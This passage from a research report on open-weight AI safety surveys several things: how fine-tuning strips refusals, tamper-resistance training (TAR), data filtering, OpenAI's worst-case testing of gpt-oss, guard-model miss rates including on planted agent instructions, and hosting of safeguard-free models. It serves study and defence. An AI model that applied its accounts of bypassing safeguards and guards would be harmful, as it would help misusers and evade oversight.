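The scores depend on the judge. Hossain and colleagues scored the same responses with a second model trained for this kind of marking, which was less severe. The Llama 3 8B assistant's average under deliberate tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.76, and the smallest Qwen3 assistant averaged only 0.55. TAR also did considerably better under the second judge, at 0.41. The two judges agreed on the broad patterns, so the conclusion that tampering works is more reliable than any particular score, including the 0.74.

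Neither judge checked whether the answers were correct. Confident, detailed instructions can score highly even when they are wrong, so the results measure a model's willingness and fluency better than the danger. StrongREJECT correlated only moderately with three other safety tests (0.54 to 0.71). The researchers themselves read only ten responses for each model and condition they checked.

Reporting the worst result from 40 settings also makes the numbers high by design. This is reasonable for measuring what a determined person can achieve, since that person could also try 40 settings.

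Model size is a more serious limit, because the models people worry about most have far more than 8 billion weights. In a preliminary test with 30 settings and one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and the Llama 3 assistant with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-weight relatives. The search and the data differed, so the apparent increase may mean little, but there was no sign that larger models resist better. The study also tested only defences that rely on refusals, not data filtering.

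### The largest current models

Recent assessments of the biggest open-weight models mostly concern their safeguards as released, and some of those safeguards were weak before anyone changed the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security mixed. The safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, so a misuser would not need to remove the safeguards to get that help.

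Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. The company would also reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons.

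The delay did not produce strong refusals. In their September 2026 analysis for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Anthropic can add filters around Claude, so the difference may come as much from those filters as from better alignment.

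The tests show how easily people can get round GLM-5.3's safeguards, but they do not measure tamper resistance. Still, if simple techniques usually work, many misusers do not need to alter the weights. Tampering would mainly give them a model that complies more reliably and that they can pass on to others. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis, puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200. A single figure from a blog is only a rough guide, but if it is approximately right, the cost would not deter a criminal group or many individuals.

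GLM-5.3 has considerable hacking abilities behind those refusals. According to Vonk, it built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release, managed 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 had completed none. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

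### What alignment still does

Most people who download a model, or use a product built on it, never change its weights, so they get whatever behaviour the developer trained. For them, alignment can prevent harm that nobody intended, such as a homework helper giving a child instructions for self-harm. It can also stop a person who asks for something harmful on impulse and would not look for another model.

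There is little direct evidence on how many low-skilled misusers give up after a refusal. The popularity of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face suggests that refusals do obstruct users, but it also shows that many of those users find a way around them.

How much protection users get depends on the developer. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the Mistral 7B assistant scored 0.64 for harmfulness before any tampering, nearly twice the Llama 3 8B assistant's score after harmless fine-tuning. For a law-abiding firm, choosing a well-aligned model can therefore matter more than avoiding fine-tuning. A firm that does fine-tune should repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the developer's published results apply only to the original weights.

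## Can training make safeguards harder to remove?

Developers usually train models for safety as if nobody will change the weights afterwards. Some researchers instead simulate tampering during training and adjust the model until its safeguards survive. Others filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that anyone who wants to misuse the model has to teach it that knowledge rather than just recover it. Filtering has produced better results so far, but nobody has yet shown that undoing either approach takes substantial resources.

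### Practising against tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal of harmful requests or suppressed knowledge of a hazardous subject. In each round of training, the developer simulates misuse by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps, checks how well the safeguard works in the altered copy, and adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard would have worked better. Each round also includes ordinary text to keep the model useful. For the safeguard that suppresses hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

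TAR looks for the weights, w, that make this total as small as possible:

a × (average of S(T(w))) + b × G(w)

T(w) stands for the weights after simulated tampering, and the average is over the kinds of tampering simulated. S is low when the safeguard still works. G is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its internal states stay close to those it had before TAR. The numbers a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness.

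The formula measures the safeguard after tampering, but the developer can change only w, the weights before tampering. Calculating exactly how a change in w would affect the weights after all 64 steps would take too much computing. TAR therefore treats the tampering as a fixed shift, T(w) = w + shift, and changes w by the correction that would have improved the safeguard at T(w).

The results depended heavily on how Tamirisa and colleagues defined S. They first tried to maximise the simulated misuser's training error, but the error jumped in the first few steps and then fell, so a misuser who trained for slightly longer would have succeeded. They then rewarded uncertainty, so that a tampered model reading hazardous text would still spread its probability over many possible next words. With this change, the simulated misuser eventually made little progress at any point in the 64 steps.

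Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to the Llama 3 8B assistant and tested it with up to 26 kinds of tampering, most lasting 500 steps. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects that serve as proxies for the truly dangerous ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the kinds of tampering. Guessing would give 25%. The last column shows general knowledge before tampering.

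| Subject | No defence | Best of four other methods, after tampering | TAR, after tampering | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The other methods lost most of their effect, while TAR kept scores fairly close to chance. But TAR also lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

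TAR protected refusals less well than it suppressed knowledge. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time with TAR and 73% without it. The model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

The averages also make TAR look safer than it is, because someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one kind of tampering to work. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance was uneven against kinds of tampering not used in training.

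### Claimed and tested resistance

Developers of defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues compared these claims with tests by other teams. As far as they know, the greatest resistance that other teams have confirmed is several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many safeguards failed within dozens of steps.

Part of this gap arises because fine-tuning can be measured in examples or in steps. Each step uses a batch of examples, so 8,000 examples in batches of 16 amount to only 500 steps. A defence can therefore meet a claim that sounds impressive and still fail after a short training run.

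The rest probably reflects who chooses the tests. After some kinds of tampering broke earlier versions of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues added them to their tests. This was good practice, but the same people still chose both the defence and the attacks. An outside team can try settings the inventors did not think of.

TAR did worse when other researchers tested it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of a comparison between data filtering and other defences because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run. The paper also cites two outside evaluations in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. TamperBench (Hossain and colleagues) likewise found that TAR made the model modestly safer but much less capable.

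Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, has a similar record. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites work in which ten examples unrelated to the removed subject were enough. If unrelated examples can bring knowledge back, the model must still have had it. This is the main reason researchers turned to models' original training data.

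### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of the models. Like Tamirisa and colleagues, they used WMDP questions and related scientific texts as a stand-in for real instructions for making weapons.

The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues has two stages. First, a keyword search looks for terms typical of threat-related biology, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier then examines the rest. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 documents to distinguish threat-related biology from ordinary biology and other text. Because the keyword search clears most documents, the classifier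 used only about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

In the main phase of training, the researchers dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, 8.4% of the total, although many were harmless. They used the classifier to spare some flagged documents only in the final phase, and for only one version of the model, which lowered the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

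Someone who always picked the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test of the models' knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model evaluates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the second test. They showed no overall loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

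The filtered models also resisted tampering better than models with safeguards added after training. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as the other safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. The filtered models' resistance to unrelated fine-tuning may be the most useful result for a law-abiding firm that wants to adapt a model, because the firm cannot bring the knowledge back by accident.

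Running ten thousand steps is still not much work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of that length takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

They place more hope in the difficulty of obtaining suitable data. Building the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than this harmless stand-in. This difficulty would stop many misusers, though perhaps not experts, who could assemble the material themselves. The argument also depends on nobody sharing a dataset or a retrained model.

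### What filtering cannot do

A filtered model can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. With the summary, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the testers also fine-tuned the model.

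This matters more now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find a document through a model could also find it without one, so the model may add little. But experts search more effectively than novices, and a model with knowledge of a field may likewise search better than one without it. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested this in large models.

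Filtering also works better for facts than for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to make toxic, and some were easier to manipulate into harmful answers than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that rudeness and a willingness to help with a crime require no precise knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost any text. Detailed laboratory knowledge appears in relatively few documents, which a developer can find and remove. Filtering therefore offers little protection against harassment or fraud, two of the uses that licences most often forbid.

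Some knowledge is equally useful for attack and defence. A model that can find flaws in software can help its owner repair them or help a criminal exploit them, and developers want models that code well because customers pay for that skill. Whether filtering can limit hacking without harming cybersecurity is an open question, according to Casper and colleagues. The best results for filtering are thus in biology, while the most pressing recent concern about open-weight models is their skill at hacking.

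Data filtering does not always work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. The two models scored about the same in biology, whereas gpt-oss should have scored lower if the filter had worked well. Casper and colleagues call this attempt ineffective.

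The result is consistent with the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, because halving a dataset leaves the model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject entirely. The models also differ in other ways, and comparing otherwise identical models with and without the filter would have been more informative. But gpt-oss shows that a developer can truthfully say it filtered the data even when filtering has not reduced the model's knowledge. Developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders cannot tell a thorough filter from a token one.

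### Does filtering work better in larger models?

The *Deep Ignorance* models are far smaller than the best open-weight models. The filtered models in the later 2026 studies are also far smaller, with at most 5 billion weights. Those later studies can still show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They removed individual medical words and passages from the training data rather than whole documents, so a history article with one paragraph on surgery would lose only that paragraph. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the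 fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models.

Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with token-level filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. This is evidence against the common objection that a model must understand a dangerous subject to know when to refuse questions about it. It also suggests that developers can combine filtering with ordinary safety alignment.

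The effect of filtering also grew with model size in a study of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues, who included researchers from AISI. These models learn patterns in natural proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The team trained models with up to 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but improved just as much on other proteins.

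However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost abilities at every model size. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79. The protein sequences are available in a public database, whereas scarce data might protect a filtered language model. Larger models cost more to fine-tune and also needed more fine-tuning relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford found that this ratio fell as language models grew, so it is unclear whether abilities filtered out of a frontier model would be harder to restore.

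Developers might get more from the documents they remove by using them as a warning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and periodically trained the model to predict some of them badly. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring the model to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
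|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the necessary fine-tuning by 20 and barely affected the prediction of general text, though it made the model somewhat worse at biology. The trend is encouraging, but undoing the defence still took very little text, equal to about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens the largest model had learned from.

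These figures are also far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used models of different sizes and measured recovery on different tasks, and a model that can predict medical text cannot necessarily answer specialist questions about it. A claim that a model "resists" a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little without a definition of failure.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge this more directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They fine-tuned the original *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the strictly filtered model could learn the practice questions as well as the unfiltered one after a preparatory step. This step takes little compute and leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. They conclude that the apparent resistance may have little to do with the missing knowledge.

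Their evidence for this is mixed. On questions the models had not been trained on, the preparation raised the filtered model's score from 45% to 54%, while the unfiltered model scored 60%. Some of the gap remained, but its size is uncertain because each test was run only three times. Rosati and colleagues make a stronger case, including a mathematical proof, for their broader point that a model lacking some knowledge will not necessarily be slow to learn it. A developer who filters the training data still has to test how quickly someone could put the knowledge back.

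### OpenAI's worst-case test

No known training method prevents tampering, but a developer can ask how dangerous the model would be if someone tampered with it as effectively as possible. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make them in biology and hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions.

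Wallace and colleagues compared the results with "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. They also used o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, as a reference point because the company had already judged it to be below High.

The biology evaluation had four main tests. One required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another covered practical know-how that researchers rarely write down. In the other two, the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one of these, scientists wrote out 52 procedures from their own work that were not available online, so that no model could have seen them in training.

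The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3.

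Further training had less effect on hacking ability. On hacking puzzles designed for professionals, the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model could break into any of five simulated computer networks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not improve its performance. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which further training on hacking did not fix.

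Wallace and colleagues also asked what gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models already available. In biology, the altered version was generally the strongest, but usually by a small margin. It was roughly level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on one test of procedures. It had a clear lead only on the 52 unpublished procedures. The comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because the team had not trained the rival models for these tasks or let them search the web in the main tests.

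OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or hacking, even after this training. OpenAI says in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* that the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, which it wanted to release. Three sets of outside reviewers, including SecureBio, examined the methods and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent. It reported both the recommendations it adopted and those it declined, which makes its testing easier to judge than most safety claims about open models. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has published pre-release tests of this kind.

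### Why the comparison goes out of date

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Before it finished the comparison, other developers released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were strong enough in biology that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance. The model's apparent contribution to the risk had shrunk, although its abilities had not changed.

Judging a model only by what it adds can miss risk that builds up across releases. If every developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last, each can say its own contribution is small, even though together they make dangerous abilities freely available. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering the total risk as well.

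The total has risen since August 2025. No model in OpenAI's test could break into a simulated network unaided, but by September 2026 GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on its own. In biology, o3 was no longer the most worrying reference point even in August 2025, because OpenAI had begun treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High that July. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones. If that held for biology, an open-weight model with abilities similar to ChatGPT Agent's would have been expected by about the middle of 2026.

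Even the assessment of gpt-oss could change. Wallace and colleagues note that better tools or more specialised training data might have elicited more capability from the model than they did. Both are likely to improve, and people who already have the weights can use them. It is too late to withdraw gpt-oss, but a developer could repeat the test on a new model during a staged release, before making the weights public.

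## What can releasers, hosts and deployers add?

A developer can call off a release until it publishes the weights. After that, control passes to the sites that store the files, the companies that run the model for customers, and the organisations that build it into their own work. Each can do things the developer no longer can, but only within its own systems.

| Stage | Who is in control | What they can do | Where their control ends |
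|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Developer | Delay, test in steps, check who downloads | At the first copy that leaves approved hands |
| Storage | Site that hosts the files | Hide, restrict or remove a model, suspend an account | At other sites and existing downloads |
| Running the model for others | Company that owns the servers | Filter, log, limit and suspend | At customers who run their own copy |
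| Use | Deployer | Add guard models, access rules and contracts | At its own systems and the people who have signed |

### Releasing a model in stages

AISI treats fully open and fully closed release as two ends of a range. In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually. It might start with a few outside testers, then offer the model through its own service, and publish the weights only if neither step reveals anything alarming. The developer can reverse every step except publication.

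However, the developer learns little from watching people use a model on a server about what they will do once they can change the weights, because the refusals and filters still work there. Worst-case tests like OpenAI's therefore belong in this period. Time alone is not enough either, since Z.ai's two-week delay did not give GLM-5.3 strong safeguards. Z.ai can enforce its limits on sensitive cyber functions on its own service, but not on downloaded copies.

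A developer can also ask people to register or prove their identity before downloading. AISI lists such "know your customer" checks as a way to learn about users and grant access selectively. They work best with small groups. If each approved person independently has a 0.5% chance of passing the file on, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. Meta limited its first Llama model to approved researchers, but unofficial copies still appeared, and Meta later failed to remove them.

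Registration is still somewhat useful after a leak. It gives the developer a record that a particular person accepted the licence, which is part of the evidence a court would want. It also deters some people who would misuse a model but do not want to give their name. Neither benefit applies to people who get the file from someone else.

Withdrawing a model slows its spread but does not remove existing copies. AISI suggests that the developer also publish a safer replacement, so that the old model becomes obsolete sooner. Law-abiding firms will probably switch because they want a maintained version, but fraudsters have no reason to unless the replacement is also more capable.

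### What a guard model catches

Most guard models are small language models. A deployer can use one to check requests, answers or both. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes one with three billion weights that runs on a single graphics processor. Many guards come with a fixed list of forbidden categories, but Shieldstral takes a rule in plain language and judges whether the content breaks it. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* suggests using it to check requests and answers, and to recognise refusals. Shieldstral returns a score, according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so the deployer can choose the score at which the system blocks content.

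That decision is a trade-off between missed harm and false alarms. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, has a strict and a loose setting. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that the version with four billion weights caught 94.6% of harmful requests on the strict setting and 78.3% on the loose one. But the strict setting classified fewer requests correctly overall, 85.7% against 91.3%, because it flagged so many harmless ones.

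Even with a low false-alarm rate, most of the requests a guard flags can be harmless, because most requests are harmless to begin with. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that the same version of Qwen3Guard missed 9% of harmful material on a clean test set and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest. If a service received a million requests a day, 5,000 of them harmful, a guard with those error rates would catch 4,550 harmful requests but also flag 39,800 harmless ones. About nine in ten flagged requests would be harmless. A deployer might therefore use the guard to select requests for a second check instead of blocking them. Speed is less of a problem, since the guard typically took about a tenth of a second.

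How much a guard misses depends heavily on its input. The table adds results from two other papers. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested a guard from Meta on ordinary violations and on instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) used dangerous and ordinary medical questions.

| Guard model | Material | Harm missed | False alarms | Source |
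|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Clean test set | 9% | 4% | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Clean test set | 38% | 7% | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Clean test set | 43% | 2% | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Selected violations | 15% | 9% | *What Can Be Enforced?* |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Instructions planted for agents | 46% | 10% | *What Can Be Enforced?* |
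| Llama Guard 3 1B | Medical questions | Under 2% | 6.4% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Medical questions | Under 2% | 1.3% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |

Llama Guard 3 8B missed 15% to 46% of the harmful material in these tests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* presents a competing guard, so its authors had some reason to choose a test on which the others did badly. But the planted instructions point to a more general problem, because Meta trained the guard to recognise harmful content and an instruction to forward someone's email does not look harmful. Deployers have to test a guard on the kinds of misuse they expect, because a good score on other kinds may not carry over.

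A guard also adds little if it mostly catches requests the main model would have refused anyway, and *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests this is common. Llama Guard 3 caught only about 5% of 105 test requests the model had answered. The medical results are consistent with this, since Llama 3.1 8B handled nearly all the dangerous questions safely on its own. A guard that blocked over 98% of them therefore lowered the harmful response rate only from 1.6% to 0.1%.

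Further training can close much of this gap, but it can also make the guard flag more harmless requests. After training on harmful requests similar to the ones it had missed, Llama Guard 3 caught 99% of them, but it also flagged 38% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples to the training cut those false alarms to 1%, and the guard still caught about 90% of the harmful requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, false alarms remained at 30%, compared with under 2% before any of this training, and the best version still had 13%.

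Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a guard more to check. A model may work through a harmful plan in detail and then refuse in its final answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on requests, reasoning and answers, using labels set by a majority vote of three large language models. Fourteen of the guards did best on requests. The eight-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard scored 88% on requests, 84% on answers and 76% on reasoning, on a measure that combines missed harm with false alarms. The guards were also very poor at quoting the passage that justified a decision, so a human reviewer would often have to find it unaided.

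Even an imperfect guard is worth having for a deployer that wants protection, because it continues to work if fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, but a deployer that doesn't want it can leave it out. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) surveyed eight sites where people share image models and identified 23,947 models that advertise uses forbidden or restricted by at least one major site. Of the 1,141 that were complete models rather than add-ons, only 45 included the safety filter available in a popular software library, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

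### Companies that run open models for customers

Many firms use an open-weight model through a managed inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and charges for access. The provider can see the traffic, as the developer of a closed model can. It can keep logs, limit what customers send and suspend accounts, and customers cannot remove a filter that runs on its servers. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, says that such providers may also offer contractual protections, support and established security controls.

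The terms of AI services forbid very different things. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record from a site that archives companies' terms, includes several examples. Hugging Face bans cryptocurrency mining, manipulation of its download and "like" counts, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Stability AI's quoted terms mainly protect the service, for instance against copying and automated access. OpenAI forbids content that could unduly influence elections, such as targeted political messaging. One company might therefore suspend a customer for something that another company's terms don't forbid.

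OpenAI's ban on the developer behind the Dean Phillips bot shows that a company can quickly enforce such terms on models it runs. The public evidence on companies that run open models mostly shows gaps. Hugging Face lets members build Spaces, web pages where anyone can try a model without installing it, and often provides the computing power. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task in June 2026 and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output for harmful content, and none checked the request. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models they tested undressed the person in an AI-generated photograph.

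Bouchaud and Semenzin ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor. Hardly any of the requests showed a recognisable public figure.

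These proportions come from one week on a few pages. Another language model classified the requests, and people checked only a sample. Some of the pictures may also have shown people who do not exist. Even so, people used the pages mainly for abuse, although the pages had no sexual branding. A filter is most likely to stop low-skilled misusers, and Hugging Face could impose one here itself because it runs the pages.

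Other companies sell access to models that a careful host would reject. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries for the models in their survey at two companies that run image models for paying customers, with 3,928 of those entries at one company. Neither company publishes usage figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often customers use these models. Some hosts compete for customers by omitting safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* describes a commercial service that commissioned a text model with its refusals removed and charges for access to it.

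The IWF's findings suggest that monitoring by hosts still deters some offenders, but offenders can move to private machines, which hosts cannot monitor.

### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face matters more than any other host because of its size, with more than 2.9 million models in July 2026. Its content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", as well as sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. Members must take steps before uploading anything to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove content and close accounts. It reserves the right to act on new risks that the policy does not list, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content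 Moderation*.

Hosts have options besides removing a model. When members flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less prominently, asking the owner to make it private, requiring people to request access, or disabling it. Reporting a model opens a public discussion, as Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains. This lets others see and contest the complaint, but it also alerts the uploader and may draw attention to the model. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that an outside company scans uploaded models for malicious code. The scan protects people who download a file from malware inside it, but it doesn't prevent the model from writing malware.

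In practice, Hugging Face leaves most models without safeguards online. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had openly marketed for offensive cyber operations. The same creator's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that, by the creator's own account, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading that version, so an access form is little evidence that a model has safeguards. Models from other creators that advertise a use in cyberattacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

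Part of the difficulty is the word "designed" in Hugging Face's rule. Removing a model's refusals does not show that someone designed it for attacks, so the company can host thousands of such models without clearly breaking the rule. Whether a model is allowed then depends largely on how its uploader describes it, and an identical file with a less candid description would be allowed. It is harder to explain why the company keeps models whose pages advertise attacks.

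People who want the models to stay online say the models have legitimate uses. The developer of a tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same story, adds the developer's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that models without restrictions help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Someone who has to repair a flaw gets little help from a model that refuses to discuss how it can be exploited.

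Woodward still thinks Hugging Face should reconsider. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees that as different from offering finished models to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to 何. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, says he feels torn and would like a compromise that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all its limits.

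*Uncensored Open-weight Models* identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend models without safeguards. It classed 25% of them as openly malicious, meant for purposes such as fraud or malware. The rest could be used for good or bad ends. A language model did the classification and nobody checked its accuracy, and public code is a poor guide to what criminals build in private. Taken at face value, though, the figures suggest that crime is neither the main use of these models nor a rare exception.

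I think Woodward's gap is the right thing to argue about. A host could narrow it without a complete ban by removing the models that advertise attacks and restricting the rest to users who pass an identity check, as security researchers would. Hugging Face can already restrict access to models. These measures would do little to stop skilled misusers, but low-skilled ones would no longer find a finished model with a simple search.

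### What happens after a takedown

The best-documented takedowns concern image models. On 23 April 2025 Civitai tightened its content rules. According to Wang and colleagues, the number of models with potentially harmful uses on an archive site jumped the next day, when 79% of the archive's entries for that month appeared. So many uploads in one day suggest that a few people copied models in bulk. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai itself hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. But the study's categories include many models that Civitai still allows, so the totals could hide a fall in the ones it banned.

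Civitai later banned models of real people altogether, under pressure from payment processors. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had counted 33,804 of these add-on models on the site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that when journalists sent Hugging Face links to models that broke its policy, it removed some, left others up, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

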